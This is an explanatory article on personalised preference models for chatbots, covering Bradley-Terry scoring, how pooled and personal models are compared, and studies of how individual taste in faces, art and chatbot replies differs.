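# Personalised preference models: why a model of one person fails for others and goes out of date

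## What is a personalised preference model, and how is its failure measured?

A preference model is a learned function that gives higher scores to the options people prefer. Chatbot developers usually call it a reward model and use it in a training procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, the preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then tune the chatbot towards replies that score well. Most preference models describe people in general, but a personalised preference model, or personal model, predicts what one particular person would choose, rate highly or judge better.

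Such a model can fail in two ways, which a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish. It may predict other people's preferences badly because they want different things. It may also become less accurate over time for the person it models, because her preferences have changed or she now faces different questions.

### From one choice to a score

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to draft a message declining an invitation. She gets two drafts, one formal and one casual, and picks the formal one. That leaves a record with three parts: the request x, the chosen reply y⁺ and the rejected reply y⁻. The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores r:

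P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a raw score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

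A developer fits the model by adjusting the parameters of r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This is logistic regression on score differences. Each record raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's, and the adjustment is largest when the model gave the rejected reply a high probability of being chosen.

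To train a pooled model, the developer combines everyone's records and ignores who made which choice. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, illustrate the problem with two users, one who prefers formal replies and one who prefers casual ones. In a made-up numerical example, Ana picks the formal reply nine times in ten, Ben picks the casual one nine times in ten, and each contributes equally many comparisons. The best score difference for Ana alone is log(0.9/0.1), about +2.2 in favour of formal. For Ben it is −2.2. In the combined data, formal wins exactly half the time, so the best difference is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The pooled model therefore gives each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, although each person's choices are 90% predictable.

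When two groups with opposing preferences differ in size, a pooled model's errors fall on the smaller group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A pooled model fitted to their choices scores the direct answer about 0.4 higher. If every annotator chooses consistently, the model predicts all of the majority's choices correctly and none of the minority's, but its overall accuracy of 60% does not show this.

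Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody treats such disagreement as noise around an agreed ranking, and that the pooled ranking need not match the average of what people want. Suppose one person scores a reply 4 points above the alternative and two others score it 1.2 points below. On average, the reply scores 0.53 points higher. But the three choose it with probabilities of 98%, 23% and 23%, so it wins only 48% of comparisons and the pooled model ranks it second. To recover the average, a developer needs repeated comparisons from the same person on the same task, and these are scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbot replies, which has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than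 three each.

### Four ways to make the model personal

The most direct approach is a separate model for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes a "reward model bank", which repeats the same Bradley-Terry fit for each user on that user's comparisons only. Each person's preferences are then stored in a complete set of model weights, and updating the model means refitting those weights with the newer choices included. This is manageable when the model is small. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) fitted individual neural networks to people's choices between hypothetical kidney patients. Eight features described each patient, and each session supplied 60 comparisons. For large language models, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical to gather enough data for a separate copy for every user, or even to store one.

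An adapter shrinks the personal part of the model to a small set of extra weights. The developer keeps the large model frozen and trains these weights to change its behaviour for one user. LoRA, the common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a big weight matrix. The private-LoRA set-up that Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* still stores 4.19 million numbers per person. When the person changes, the developer must retrain or replace the adapter, a burden that Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Fleet Pilot*. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid a separate training run for each user by training a second network that generates the adapter's weights from a user's profile. Most of this adapter work personalises the language model that produces the text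 or label, rather than a model that scores replies, but adapters for a scoring model would also need to be stored and updated.

The third approach keeps only a short vector of personal weights over features that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x, y)

Here each φ scores one aspect of a reply, such as formality or conciseness, and the w's record how much user u cares about it. Suppose the formal reply has feature values (1, 0) and the casual one (0, 1), while Ana's weights are (0.9, 0.1) and Ben's are (0.1, 0.9). Ana then scores the formal reply 0.9 and the casual one 0.1, which gives her a 69% chance of picking formal. Ben's scores are the reverse. In this example, two weights per person are enough to avoid the collapse in the pooled model. Real systems don't use many more. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) mixes two base functions. Sui and colleagues, who personalise a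 language model rather than a scorer, fit eight numbers per person, about half a million times fewer than in their private adapter, not counting the components that all users share.

To update the model, the developer holds the shared features fixed and refits the few weights. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), each persona starts with the same equal weights, and Bayes' rule adjusts them as comparisons come in. This is a form of partial pooling, in which the estimate combines a person's own data with a common starting point.

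This approach can represent only those differences between people that the shared features can express. It also matters whether the weights on those features can be negative. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested methods on synthetic users with opposite tastes on a single shared feature. An earlier method that allows only non-negative weights reached 51% accuracy, because it could not represent one user disliking what another liked. Their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%.

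Finally, a system can leave all weights unchanged and store information about the person as text. A shared model reads the person's past choices, or a written profile, each time it scores something. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) produces a readable persona prompt from a user's earlier interactions. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) includes both variants among its comparison methods, one that reads raw preference pairs and one that reads a summary. Updating the text can be as simple as adding a line, but the model may not use that line well. Du and colleagues warn that long records bring in stale and contradictory evidence, while summaries can drop preferences that emerged recently.

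### Two gaps and one table

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons (ones the developer kept out of training) in which the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose. Random guessing gets 50%. Lee and colleagues pool all test comparisons, whereas *One Adapts to Any* computes accuracy for each user and then averages, which stops users with many comparisons from dominating the result. Computing accuracy per user is better for questions about individuals, but each person's figure is noisy. In the data that Eldagla and colleagues used from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot replies, the median person has 15 test comparisons, so one answer changes that person's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

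The transfer gap is a personal model's accuracy on its own person minus its accuracy on other people over the same period. The ageing gap is its accuracy on its own person soon after training minus its accuracy on them later. Measuring both gaps takes four tests: testing the model on its own person now, testing it on that person later, testing it on other people now, and comparing it with a pooled model on the same items. The accuracies below are invented.

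| Invented accuracies | Ana, now | Ana, a year later | Other people, now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's personal model | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| Pooled model | 66% | 65% | 67% |

Ana's model has a transfer gap of 15 points (76 − 61) and an ageing gap of 7 (76 − 69). The pooled model scores about the same on Ana as on the others, so the others are not simply harder to predict. It loses only 1 point over the year, so most of the 7-point loss comes from Ana's model going out of date rather than from harder questions. After that year, Ana's model still predicts her answers 4 points better than the pooled model does, but the pooled model is better for everyone else. Ana will sometimes contradict her own earlier answers, which limits how accurate any predictor can be (the noise ceiling), so 76% may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

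### What goes wrong when a test is missing

A personalised model can beat a generic one just by modelling everyone better, which testing it on other people can reveal. Eldagla and colleagues found this on Community Alignment, a large dataset of preferences from five countries, where their personalised method beat an off-the-shelf reward model by 3 points. When they set every user's personal weights to zero, leaving only the part all users share, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. Scoring a user's comparisons with a random other user's model made no difference either. On synthetic users with planted tastes, the same swap lowered accuracy by 40 points, so the method can find strong individual preferences of that kind. The 3-point gain on the real data therefore came from modelling the population better, although, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge, weaker individual preferences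 may still exist in that data.

Leaving out the pooled model causes the opposite mistake, because a large transfer gap may mean either that the personal model is very good for its own person or that someone else's model is harmful. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, separated the two on a news-labelling task in which a language model uses articles from a user's history. The design problem is the same, although the task does not test taste. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random other user's, a gap of 10.1 points before rounding. A model trained with no history scored 77.1%. The user's own history therefore added 2.3 points, and the rest of the gap was harm from using another user's history, largely because that user's articles cover other topics. Category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of the gap.

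The baseline must also be trained without personal data. When Romanova and colleagues only hid the history from a model that had learned to rely on it, the apparent benefit of personalisation doubled to 4.8 points.

*AdaptArena* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, includes a no-profile baseline. When it swaps records between the users with the most contradictory preferences, success falls to between 7.5% and 9.0%, close to that baseline. *AdaptArena* takes this as evidence that the agents use the person's preferences rather than only overlap between tasks, since overlap alone should have left some benefit. That inference seems too quick, because a contradictory record could do enough harm to cancel any benefit from the overlap.

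[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That inference is too quick: a contradictory record could do enough harm to cancel whatever the overlap contributes."]

A personal model needs a test today and another later, because a high score today doesn't show how well the model will do next year, and a low score next year might come from a model that was never any good. The pooled model needs a later test as well, because models of whole populations also go out of date. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes a recommender, trained on interactions from before 2022, that kept 97% of its initial performance after one week and between 63% and 73% after three years. If a personal model lost as much over the same period, the loss might not be due to any change specific to that person.

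Eldagla and colleagues had all their synthetic users judge the same 1,200 replies. If each user had judged only replies written for that user, a single pooled model could have scored well by detecting whom a reply was written for, without capturing individual taste. They also held out whole prompts, so that no reply text appeared in both training and testing.

Many studies reverse the swap and test other people's models on Ana's choices instead of her model on theirs. If every model is tested on every person and each pairing counts equally, both versions give the same average gap because they average the same mismatched pairs. The results for Ana alone can differ, because the reverse version holds her questions and her inconsistency fixed, while the forward version also depends on how predictable the other people are.

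The pooled and personal models should also be of the same kind. Keswani and colleagues found that their pooled model had higher error than their personal ones. But the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, while the personal ones were small networks built for the eight patient features, so some of the difference may come from the architecture rather than the pooling.

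## How do people's preferences differ from one another?

The accuracy of Ana's model for other people depends on how much, and in what way, their tastes differ from hers. If everybody wanted the same things, one model would work equally well for everyone and the transfer gap would be zero. Most of the careful measurements of these differences come from psychologists who asked people to rate faces and pictures.

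### Shared taste and private taste

Two people can give the same face different ratings because they disagree about it, because one of them gives high marks to everything, or because one of them answered carelessly. Telling these causes apart requires each person to rate every face at least twice.

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, collected such ratings for facial attractiveness. Hönekopp defined shared taste as the standards that make two judges agree to some extent, and private taste as one judge's standards that produce repeatable disagreement with the shared ones. Hönekopp showed that average ratings can be very reliable even when individual judges agree little. If 80 judges correlate with each other at only 0.10, their average ratings still reach a reliability of 0.90, because averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each judge. Most researchers at the time had inferred from the high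 reliability of average ratings in their studies that people largely agree about faces.

Hönekopp's method splits the variance of the ratings into parts. Suppose Peter, Paul and Mary have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. The spread between these averages is shared taste. Anne rates the three faces 3, 4 and 7, and does so again a week later. Her 2 extra points for Mary are private taste. If she had dropped Mary to 5 the second time, the extra points would mostly count as error. The beholder index gives private taste as a share of the stable variance V:

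bi = V(judge × face) / (V(judge × face) + V(face))

In the first experiment, 31 people rated 77 faces twice, a week apart. Differences between faces made up 34.0% of the variance and combinations of judge and face made up 32.7%, so the index was 32.7 / (32.7 + 34.0) = 0.49. An experiment with Asian, Black and Caucasian judges and faces gave 0.56, and one with 100 students gave 0.44. The three figures rise to between 0.57 and 0.65 if private taste also includes how generously each judge rates faces overall. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a preference model because it only compares options.

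The index also depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp kept only faces with middling average ratings, it rose to 0.84 on average across the experiments. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 0.35. The variance due to private taste was similar in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the shared variance rose from 0.13 in the first to 1.26 in the second. So the estimate that about half of taste in faces is private depends on the faces used as well as on the people judging them.

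How much people's preferences differ also depends on what they are rating. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. About half of the women rated by their own taste, and the rest guessed what other people would like. Among those who used their own taste, the private share was 74% for the artworks and 36% for the faces. The artworks produced twice as much private variance as the faces and well under half as much shared variance. Any two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, while a woman's own ratings a week apart correlated at 0.71.

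How much of a person's judgement is particular to them depends on the question, even when the faces are the same. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports that when people judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their answers correlated almost as well with other people's answers (0.79) as with their own earlier ones (0.87). For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 with other people's answers and 0.62 with their own earlier ones.

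### Different emphasis or opposite taste

A private share of 74% can come from different kinds of disagreement. One person may care more about colour than another does, or may dislike exactly the paintings that the other likes. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to tell these cases apart.

The approach is the one with shared features and personal weights, here with eight features, f_i, for each item i. A neural network reads some of a person's judgements and turns them into a code of four numbers, which sets that person's weights. Higashi compared four models, each allowing people to differ in more ways than the one before. In simplified form, leaving out constants, their predictions for person k are:

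| Model | Predicted rating of item i | What can differ between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | w · f_i | Nothing |
| D1 | (s_k ⊙ w) · f_i, with every s_k above 0 | How much each feature matters |
| D2 | (w + v_k) · f_i | Also which end of a feature they prefer |
| D3 | (w + v_k) · f_i + u_ki | Also a liking for particular items |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The multipliers in D1 are positive, so a feature that raises the population's ratings must also raise each person's. D2 drops that restriction.

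Higashi fitted the models to nine tenths of the people, inferred a code for each remaining person from some of their judgements, and predicted the rest of that person's judgements. Differences of emphasis are enough to describe the data unless D2 predicts better than D1. The table gives accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. The gain from D1 is measured against D0, which can differ slightly from the plain population average.

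| Items (dataset) | Ratings used per person | Population average | Gain from reweighting (D1) | Further gain from D2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces (London Set) | 20 | 0.59 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 100 | 0.44 | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| Photographs (EVA) | 100 | 0.43 | +0.017 | +0.020 |
| Photographs (AADB) | 100 | 0.48 | +0.029 | +0.003 |
| Jokes (Jester) | 50 | 0.34 | +0.056 | +0.004 |

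For most of the face data, reweighting was enough. For artworks, the gain from personalisation was much larger, at +0.092 with only 20 ratings per person, and D2 increased it further. The two photograph datasets gave conflicting results for D2, and Higashi could not establish why.

Shared taste was weakest for jokes, yet D2 added almost nothing, so a lot of disagreement doesn't by itself imply opposite tastes. This result deserves less weight than the others. A simpler method, which predicts a person's ratings directly from other raters' ratings, gained about +0.10 from 50 jokes, so Higashi's models missed a good part of what is personal about humour.

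Item-specific likings (D3) did not help with new faces. In the London Set, D3's correlation was 0.203 on faces that neither the model nor the rater had seen, compared with 0.441 for D1.

People's ratings can vary widely but reveal very little about individual preferences that a model can use. In a dataset of 55 people rating smells, 68% of the variance remained after Higashi removed each person's average and each smell's average. Personalisation still produced no detectable improvement. When people smelled the same molecule again, the remaining parts of their first and second ratings had a correlation of only 0.31.

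Gains in correlation look small partly because the population average already predicts many ratings well. Higashi therefore also looked at pairs of items that the population rates almost equally but the individual doesn't. On these pairs, the population average predicts the individual's choice at close to chance. D1 picked the item the person preferred in 57% of the pairs for faces, 62% for artworks, 56% to 66% for photographs and 54% for jokes. These figures are closer to the pairwise accuracy that developers report for preference models, although they cover only the pairs where a pooled model helps least.

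### Raters on the opposite side

D1 can imitate opposite tastes by learning two copies of a feature with opposite signs and giving different people different amounts of each. So Higashi also estimated each person's weights directly from their ratings and checked whether those weights pointed the same way as the population's. The weights pointed away overall for 1.6% of the London Set's face raters, none of the 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces in another dataset, and 9.6% of the 553 people who rated artworks in LAPIS.

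The art raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art, which accounted for 64% of the variance between their weights. The population as a whole leaned towards figurative art, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. Most of these people shared enough of the majority's other preferences that their weights as a whole still pointed the same way as the majority's, so only 9.6% of raters had weights that pointed the opposite way overall.

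The weights formed a single hump, so people who prefer abstract art were not a separate group. The population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a bell curve centred there has 27% of its area on the other side of zero, close to the 28% Higashi found. Sorting users into a figurative group and an abstract group would therefore split a continuous range at a point where many people have no strong preference. The 28% also depends somewhat on how features are extracted from the images, as other methods gave figures from 24% to 30%.

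How much preferences differ also depends on who is rating. In the XPASS-Vis dataset, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1% of them had preferences opposed to those of their population overall, and the gain from reweighting was +0.028 instead of +0.123. Higashi doesn't give a figure for this group comparable to the 28%, but 7% of them preferred abstract art, compared with 17% of the LAPIS raters.

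Higashi found that neither the students' smaller sample nor the population used for training explained the difference. Cutting LAPIS to 129 raters with 227 ratings each still left a gain of +0.093. A model trained on the LAPIS raters gained only +0.043 for the students, while one trained on the students gained +0.085 for the LAPIS raters. The students differed less from one another in their ratings. The LAPIS raters were mostly European members of the public who had answered an open call, so culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale could be responsible, and two samples aren't enough to tell which. The students were also less consistent when they rated the same artwork twice (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.71 in LAPIS), which would make personal differences harder to detect.

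The students also rated fashion and landscapes. Having opposite tastes in art did not predict having opposite tastes in fashion or landscapes. But how closely a person followed the majority was weakly correlated across domains, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.29.

The whole analysis warrants some caution because Higashi did not preregister it, chose the four models after analysing the first dataset, and came up with the interpretation of the art results after seeing them. Simulated raters with a continuous spread of weights reproduced the main pattern, which gives some support, but the 28% still rests on only one large art dataset.

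The only evidence that the personal codes last beyond one session comes from faces. In one experiment, 1,682 people arranged 20 faces on a screen so that faces with similar personalities were close together, then repeated the task on a later day. Codes from the original session predicted the later arrangements with a correlation of 0.367, compared with 0.329 for the population average. This advantage of 0.038 is nearly as large as the advantage of 0.043 within the original session. The codes themselves were less stable. Two estimates from the same session agreed at 0.77, but estimates from the two days agreed at only 0.49, and some of that drop may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

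### Why opposite tastes are worse to borrow

Suppose Ana's weights on figurativeness and colour are (2, 1), Ben's are (1, 2) and Cara's are (−2, 1). Ana and Ben like the same things to different degrees. Cara shares Ana's liking for colour but prefers abstract art. Assume each person always chooses the painting they score higher, and the differences between paintings on the two features are independent and follow the same bell curve. The share of pairs of paintings on which two people agree is then 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their weights.

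| Person | Angle from Ana's weights | Ana's model is right | A model pooling Ana and this person is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben (1, 2) | 37° | 80% | 90% |
| Cara (−2, 1) | 127° | 30% | 65% |

Ana's model predicts Ben's choices fairly well. It goes wrong only when one painting is more figurative, the other is more colourful, and Ana and Ben resolve that trade-off differently. If two people's weights have the same signs, the angle between their weight vectors can't exceed 90°, so under these assumptions one person's model is never worse than a coin toss at predicting the other's choices. Ana's model does much worse than a coin toss for Cara, and the better it captures Ana's taste, the more often it will be wrong about Cara's.

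Although Ana's model would predict Ben's preferences better than a coin toss, the pooled model would do better still. In Higashi's face data, the code of another person chosen at random predicted worse than the population average.

If 28% of raters in the LAPIS data are on one side of zero and 72% are on the other, two randomly chosen raters will be on opposite sides about 40% of the time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72). Many of those pairs include someone close to zero, for whom the difference between abstract and figurative art hardly matters, so using one person's model for another will not always work as badly as it does for Cara.

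The remedies also differ. Averaging Ana's weights with the population's moves them closer to Ben's, and the model can then use a few of Ben's own choices to correct the emphasis. For Cara, the population average may have the wrong sign, so the model must allow negative weights and have enough of her choices to overturn the average.

### Choices between chatbot replies

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) covers people's preferences between chatbots, which are closer to what a chatbot developer wants to predict than preferences for faces or paintings. Prolific sells researchers and companies access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that software can't replace them. In its HUMAINE project, a person talks to two anonymous models about whatever they like, compares them on four aspects such as communication style and trust, and picks an overall winner. The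 data run to June 2026 and include 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people in the UK and US, on 51 models.

Prolific tried to predict the winner from features of the conversations, including length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, and was about the same for people whose votes Prolific had kept out of training. Prolific then had a language model predict the winner after reading both conversations and the rater's past reasoning. This changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Sorting raters into hidden preference classes did not improve it.

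The remaining third of the votes could reflect tastes that the predictors failed to capture, or inconsistency in the raters. Having the same people judge the same comparisons twice would help distinguish the two, but Prolific has not run this test. It notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variance across the five ratings people give, and suggests that the match with the predictors' 66% accuracy is probably no coincidence. That argument is weak because a share of variance and a share of correct guesses are different quantities, and a predictor with no information already gets half of its guesses right.

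People differed in how they reached their choices. Prolific classified each vote by how the four ratings related to the overall winner. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the winner. In 41%, only some did and the others were ties. In the remaining 17%, at least one rating favoured the loser, as when someone picked the friendlier model despite trusting it less. Among the 9,681 people who made at least two comparisons, a person repeated the same detailed pattern about 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even across different topics and models.

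This consistency is of limited use to a preference model. The pattern comes from the ratings themselves, so it is available only after the person has voted. It may also partly reflect how readily someone ticks "tie". A rater's history did help predict whether they would declare a winner, raising performance from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Age, sex and country are weak guides

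The evidence suggests that demographic groups don't differ enough in taste for a developer to give a new user a model fitted to similar people. Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity explain about 1% of the differences in how people judge. However, the specific measurement it gives for that figure is how much people write in optional comments, which is only loosely related to preference. It also reports a very weak association between demographics and judging style, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V).

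Higashi found much the same with faces and art. The biggest difference between raters in the London Set was whether they gave higher ratings to men's or women's faces. A person's code explained 71% of the variance in this preference. But when it was used to predict which of four groups the person belonged to, defined by sex and sexual orientation, it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In LAPIS, the code explained over 80% of the variance in how much people liked abstract art, but none of the variance in age. It was barely related even to how interested people said they were in art.

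Small tendencies can still show up in averages over thousands of people. In HUMAINE, Claude Opus and GPT-chat models rank three to four places higher in the UK than in the US, while DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the US. These differences are useful to someone launching a product in one country, but they are of very little help in predicting what the next user will prefer. Ten to twenty of that user's own judgements are a better starting point, at least for faces and art.

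### Is taste in chatbot replies really so uniform?

Individual differences appear large for art and small for choices between chatbot replies. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that removing the personal weights barely changed accuracy, which also suggests small differences for chatbots. But the evidence for art is much stronger, because the typical LAPIS rater judged 479 artworks and each artwork had about 24 raters. HUMAINE has an average of 2.1 clear votes per person, and only about one participant in ten made five or more comparisons. Higashi's models needed 10 to 20 judgements to learn a person's taste, so a large personal difference could easily go unnoticed with only two votes.

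A private share can't be calculated from HUMAINE either, because each participant rates only their own conversations. If Ana prefers one model and Ben prefers the other, their tastes may differ, or one model may have answered Ana's questions better and the other Ben's. Prolific thinks people largely agree on which reply is better when they pick a winner. This is plausible, but the study's design doesn't test it.

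The choice of models probably matters as well. HUMAINE compares 51 models of very different quality, much like a set of faces ranging from very attractive to very unattractive. In Hönekopp's data, that kind of range cut the private share to 0.35 without reducing private taste itself. Prolific reports that more of its comparisons are now close to ties on substance, because the models have become more alike in quality. If private taste in replies stays as strong, it should decide a growing share of these choices, and a personal model would have more to add.

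## What happens when one person's model is applied to someone else?

In the painting example, Ana's model predicted 80% of Ben's choices and 30% of Cara's. Those percentages come from the angle formula, which gives the expected loss of accuracy in the simplest case, where the model predicts Ana's choices perfectly and people differ only in taste. Experiments that swap users' data give more mixed results, partly because a swap often changes the topic as well as the taste.

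### The angle formula

Suppose two people score options on the same features, one with weights a and the other with weights b. For any two options, let d be the first option's feature values minus the second's. Each person prefers the first option when the dot product of their weights with d is positive, so they disagree when a · d and b · d have opposite signs.

Only the part of d that lies in the plane containing a and b affects either product, so the problem is two-dimensional however many features there are. In that plane, a line at right angles to a separates the differences one person likes from those she dislikes, and a line at right angles to b does the same for the other person. The two people disagree when d falls between these lines, in either of two opposite wedges. Each wedge is as wide as θ, the angle between a and b. If d is equally likely to point in any direction, it lands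 in a wedge with probability 2θ/2π, so:

agreement = 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians

Two people whose tastes are 60° apart agree on 67% of comparisons, and two people 120° apart agree on 33%. A model that has learned the first person's weights exactly predicts the second person's choices correctly at these same rates.

People also make mistakes. If each person has probability e of picking the option they score lower, whatever the options are, the model is right about its own person with probability 1 − e. If p is the agreement from the formula, the model is right about the other person with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), and the transfer gap is (1 − 2e)θ/π.

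| Angle | Answer errors | Accuracy on own person | Accuracy on other person | Transfer gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | None | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| 60° | 20% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 120° | None | 100% | 33% | 67 points |
| 120° | 20% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

A small transfer gap can mean that two people want similar things or that they answer carelessly. Errors in their answers pull every accuracy towards 50%, which shrinks the gap even though nobody's taste has changed.

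The same ambiguity affects raw agreement between people. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers judged the same 600 pairs of app screens, all generated by language models. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs. By the formula, their tastes would be 68° apart on average if nobody made errors, and about 55° apart if each designer made errors on 10% of pairs. If the error rate were 25%, designers with identical tastes would agree on only 62.5% of pairs. Each designer judged each pair once, so the data can't rule this out. However, the designers' written explanations suggest some real differences. For example, some wanted dense screens that show every option, while others wanted sparse ones.

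### Where the formula breaks down

Options rarely differ equally in all directions, and this affects how often two people agree. Suppose two people both value quality but have opposite tastes in style, with weights of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Their weights are 120° apart, so they should agree on 33% of comparisons if options differ equally in quality and style. If options typically differ three times as much in quality as in style, the effect is the same as tripling the quality weights, to (1.5, 0.87) and (1.5, −0.87). These are only 60° apart, so the two people now agree on 67% of comparisons, although their tastes haven't changed.

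If the differences follow a bell curve with covariance matrix Σ, the angle to put in the formula satisfies:

cos θ = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The transfer gap therefore depends on the options being compared as well as on the two people. Peng and colleagues found that the same designers agreed on 72% of pairs showing forms but on only 54% to 57% of those showing login, camera, media-player or terms-and-conditions screens, so no single angle fits both levels of agreement.

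People's error rate also varies, and under the Bradley-Terry model it is highest when two options score almost equally. If two people have similar tastes, the comparisons they disagree on are mostly close calls for both, so a borrowed model's mistakes lower its accuracy less than the table suggests. For people more than 90° apart, the table understates the loss in accuracy.

The formula also assumes that both people use the same features and that the model has recovered the weights exactly. Real personal models often fall far short of that.

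### Swapping users' histories

The usual experiment takes a system that reads a user's history and gives it another user's history instead. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads eight examples of a user's writing and generates an adapter for a language model small enough to run on a phone. In one test, the language model wrote Amazon reviews on the user's behalf, and these were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated review shares with the one the user wrote. For the swap, each user got an adapter generated from another user's examples. The baseline was a single adapter trained on everybody's reviews, with no personal examples.

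*AdaptArena* ran its swap on web-browsing agents, using ten invented users with twelve preferences each, such as driving rather than cycling. An agent retrieves two of the user's past browsing sessions, infers a preference from them and attempts a task that doesn't mention that preference.

| Test | Own history | No personal data | Another user's history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, smaller adapter (rank 4), ROUGE-1 | 34.08 | 33.06 | 31.93 |
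| Reviews, larger adapter (rank 32), ROUGE-1 | 34.79 | 33.41 | 33.10 |
| Web tasks, Gemini-3-Pro, success | 15.6% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Web tasks, GPT-5-mini, success | 11.7% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Web tasks, Qwen-3.5-27B, success | 11.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

With the smaller adapter, replacing a user's adapter with another user's lowered performance by 2.15 points. Losing the benefit of the user's own examples accounted for 1.02 points, and harm from the other user's examples accounted for 1.13. With the larger adapter, harm accounted for only 0.31 of the 1.69 points lost, and 43% of users did better with another user's adapter than with the shared one. Augenstein and colleagues tested the swap on one dataset and one language model and give no error margins, so the difference between the two sizes may not hold elsewhere.

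They also measured the probability the language model assigned to the user's actual review. By that measure, a stranger's adapter did worse than the shared one for every user at both sizes. But the user's own smaller adapter was no better than the shared one on average, and it helped only 40% of users. The evidence that using a stranger's history does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that using the user's own history helps.

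In the web tasks, another person's history didn't help and did almost no measurable harm. Gemini-3-Pro completed 75 of the 480 tasks with the user's own history, 37 with no history and 36 with another person's. With another person's history instead of none, each of the other two models completed either one fewer task or the same number.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the web agents already failed more than nine tasks in ten without a profile, so a wrong preference could not lower their success rate much. The shared review model already produces much of what a typical review contains, and a badly fitting adapter can spoil that.

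How the system uses the history probably matters too. An adapter changes the calculation behind every word, whereas a web agent gets a short note about the user's preference, which may be wrong or may not affect what the agent does. Even with the right history, the agents' behaviour matched the relevant preference in only 22% to 30% of tasks, so the wrong history would often have made no difference. Neither study tested these explanations.

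Neither experiment tests whether a model can predict a person's judgements. A model can imitate Ana's reviews but be unable to tell which of two reviews she would prefer. A web agent can infer a user's preference correctly and still fail to finish the task, as Gemini-3-Pro did in about half of the cases where its behaviour matched the preference. The results show that using the wrong person's data can worsen performance, but they don't measure the transfer gap for preference models.

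### When a stranger's history helps

In the news-labelling experiment by Romanova and colleagues, the effect of using a stranger's history depended on which stranger it came from. With a random user's history, the model was 7.9 points less accurate than one trained without any history. With the history of a user who read similar articles, it was only 1.3 points less accurate. The researchers then assembled artificial histories from several strangers' articles, matching the categories in the target user's own history. These gave 78.4% accuracy, better than no history and only 0.9 points below the result with the user's own history.

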